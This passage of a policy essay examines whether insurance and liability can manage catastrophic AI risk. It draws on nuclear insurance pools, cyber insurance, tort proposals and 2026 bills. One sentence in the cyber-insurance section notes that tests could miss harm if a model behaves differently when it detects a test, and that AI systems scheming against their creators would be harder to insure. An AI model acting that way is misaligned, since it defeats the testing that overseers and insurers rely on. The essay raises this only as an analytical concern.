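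A mutual would have trouble spreading the risk. Suppose five developers each bought a $2 billion policy for an annual premium of 8% of the limit. Together they would pay $800 million a year, so one full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. If the same flaw appeared in all five companies' models, the mutual would owe $10 billion. The nuclear pools avoided this problem by dividing each reactor's risk among more than 200 insurers, and a mutual would need a similar number of reinsurers.

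Trout's account of how the nuclear pools began is also questionable. Trout says the government had to force insurers to cover reactors, but according to Butler's history, they formed the pools over a year before the Price-Anderson Act. The nuclear case is therefore evidence that insurers will pool a frightening risk when customers want the cover and the government may take the worst losses, but not that the government can compel them to do so.

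### Reactors and AI models

The nuclear path depends on developers needing insurance, and they may not. Power companies would not build reactors without protection from liability, but AI developers have built and sold the most capable models in the world with little insurance against catastrophes. A law would therefore have to create the demand that already existed in 1957.

The largest developers could also pay big claims themselves. Trout judged in mid-2025 that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but might bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two might raise the money from investors, but a disaster that led to such a claim could drive investors away.

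A reactor also stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it, and the law defines nuclear material precisely enough that the 1958 exclusion could set a threshold of 250 grams of uranium-235. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that European law presumes a model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can measure that but cannot tell from it what the model can do, and the threshold does not stop anyone from copying the finished model. If a thief copied a model and ran it abroad, the developer's insurer could no longer inspect or suspend anything. Kierans and colleagues argue that the developer should remain responsible in such cases, because nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security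 was inadequate.

Liability is also harder to establish across borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the company, but it is unsettled whether they can hold the American developer liable. International nuclear conventions address similar questions, but Tran doubts that countries racing to build AI will easily agree on a shared system. Tran also asks why taxpayers should guarantee a private technology that does not clearly serve the public in the way vaccines or energy do, an objection that also applies to a purely American backstop.

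The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one of Trout's. Hatz argues that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable, although many critics think the two technologies are too different. Here, the main reason is bargaining power. Congress could demand a lot from power companies in 1957 because they needed its help to start.

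### The lesson from cyber insurance

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI safer even if developers could buy it. Their evidence is cyber insurance, which the American government once hoped would improve security across the economy. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The department expected insurers to learn which defenses worked and reward customers who used them, much as fire insurers had encouraged the use of sprinklers.

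The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had poor data, and attackers changed their methods. The jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. They relied on questionnaires that could show whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Most then based prices on a customer's revenue and industry, so spending more on security rarely made a policy cheaper.

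AI has the same problems, and some are worse. A later article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), points out that a victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware, in which case the loss will not appear in data on AI. Experts also don't agree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to help customers avoid blame instead of reducing the risk. After an attack, cyber insurers often send lawyers, who may discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong in case a plaintiff finds it.

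In reply, Trout says that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody could do with a reactor. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' networks continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. Trout blames the law for the problem with lawyers. In the 1910s, states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault, so insurers had little to gain from arguing about blame and sent safety engineers instead. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

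The workplace example is only partly reassuring, because injuries were common enough for insurers to see which machines caused them. Testing also works better for common failures. A thousand trials can show how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but they are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million uses. They could also miss harmful behavior if a model acts differently when it detects a test, and Trout concedes that AI systems scheming against their creators would make the risk harder to insure.

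Trout also argues that even crude prices would help. If premiums rise with a developer's size, rapid expansion becomes more expensive, which could slow the race between companies. The effect would be very small for the biggest firms. At 8%, a $2 billion policy costs $160 million a year, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon.

The two sides disagree less about specialist insurers. Abraham and Schwarcz, in an earlier article that Trout cites, accept that insurers focused on one industry can reduce losses. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers and has a small number of similar customers, whereas a cyber insurer has thousands of very different ones and loses business if it asks too many questions. Compulsory insurance for a few AI developers would be closer to the nuclear case, though the insurer would be trying to assess a technology that changes every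 few months.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report incidents and test their systems. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the meeting about cyber insurance. Better reporting would help insurers too, so the two approaches are less opposed than the articles' titles suggest.

### Using liability without insurance

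Weil (2024) puts much more faith in the courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* argues that developers and their customers enjoy most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk, and that making developers pay for harm corrects this directly. Weil prefers a rule that treats building frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, so that developers would owe compensation even if they had been careful.

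Ordinary compensation does little to deter harms too large to pay for, because a bankrupt company loses no more from a million deaths than from ten thousand. Weil proposes punitive damages, extra payments meant to punish, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, if an AI agent causes $1 million of harm, and the evidence suggests that the same failure had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected cost of that catastrophe is $100 million. A court could add that amount to the award, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has money.

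This requires a jury to estimate a probability that insurers have refused to estimate. A probability of 1 in a million would mean a punishment of $10 million, and 1 in 10,000 would mean $1 billion. Weil acknowledges other limits in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. Liability does not give a company enough reason to do safety research that would mostly benefit its competitors, and it cannot work in this way if the first serious accident is also the catastrophe.

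Weil would also use insurance differently from Trout. According to Trout, Weil wants the insurer to pay only after the developer has spent all its own assets. That would leave the developer with its full incentive to avoid an accident, but in practice the insurer would be covering a company that was about to go out of business.

Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it makes insuring them much more expensive without making AI much safer. Developers would presumably pass the cost to customers, who may already have health insurance. The objection is weaker for a catastrophe, because the victims may never have been customers and the harm could far exceed what their own policies would pay.

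Another proposal, "shared residual liability", is modeled on the state funds that protect customers of failed insurers. As described on Oxford Law Blogs, it would require frontier companies to jointly pay any catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not. If a developer caused $100 billion of harm and could pay $40 billion, four competitors might owe $15 billion each. The companies would have a strong reason to watch one another, as reactor owners do. But a reactor owner's share is capped, and a developer is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a rival's mistake.

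### What exclusions do to safety policies

Leading developers publish safety policies that describe the tests and safeguards they will use before releasing a dangerous model. An insurer could make following such a policy a condition of cover, inspect the company's tests, charge more if they were weak, and suspend cover if the company skipped them. Nuclear property insurers could likewise suspend cover when an owner refused to shut down a dangerous machine.

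An insurer that has excluded catastrophic AI losses has no financial reason to inspect developers or hold them to their promises. It pays nothing if a developer breaks its promise and a disaster follows, and it would spend money on inspections that its competitors avoid. Allen calls this "regulating by withdrawal", meaning that insurers make AI harder to use without giving anyone a standard to meet.

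Without insurance premiums, developers lose a financial incentive that could be large compared with existing penalties. California's 2025 law requires big developers to report their safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits fines to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. On a $2 billion policy, a developer charged a 10% premium instead of 6% would pay $80 million more every year.

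Even an insurer that covers catastrophes has no financial reason to pay for safeguards that only reduce losses above its policy limit. With a $2 billion limit, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. Trout argues that measures against large accidents should also reduce the risk of the very largest. That seems reasonable for general precautions such as securing a model against theft, but less so for dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

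If courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with its industry, a single insurer for all developers could save money by keeping everyone's standards low. Trout therefore prefers liability without fault. But courts can sometimes reject a whole industry's habits. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats lacked one.

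Enforcing safety through insurance can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If the insurer refuses to pay because the developer ignored its safety policy, victims lose compensation in the cases where the developer behaved worst. A law could solve this by requiring the insurer to pay victims first and then letting it recover the money from the developer.

### Bills in 2026

No bill introduced in Congress or a state legislature in 2026 appears to require AI developers to buy catastrophe insurance or to create a public backstop for AI losses. The main proposals concern liability, audits and safety rules.

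In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trahan has also worked with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, on a bill that would make large developers undergo independent audits and publish reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early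 January 2027 will lapse.

These ideas would still affect insurance. Audits could give insurers some of the information they lack, and easier lawsuits would make developers want more cover. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for the states written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, would go further and make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault.

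Illinois's SB 3444 would instead protect developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI's support suggests that developers want liability protection from legislators, which could give a government the bargaining power that is otherwise missing from the comparison with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act also limited liability, but it guaranteed money for victims. SB 3444's reported conditions concern only a developer's conduct and published reports, so victims could lose their claim against the developer without gaining a fund to replace it.
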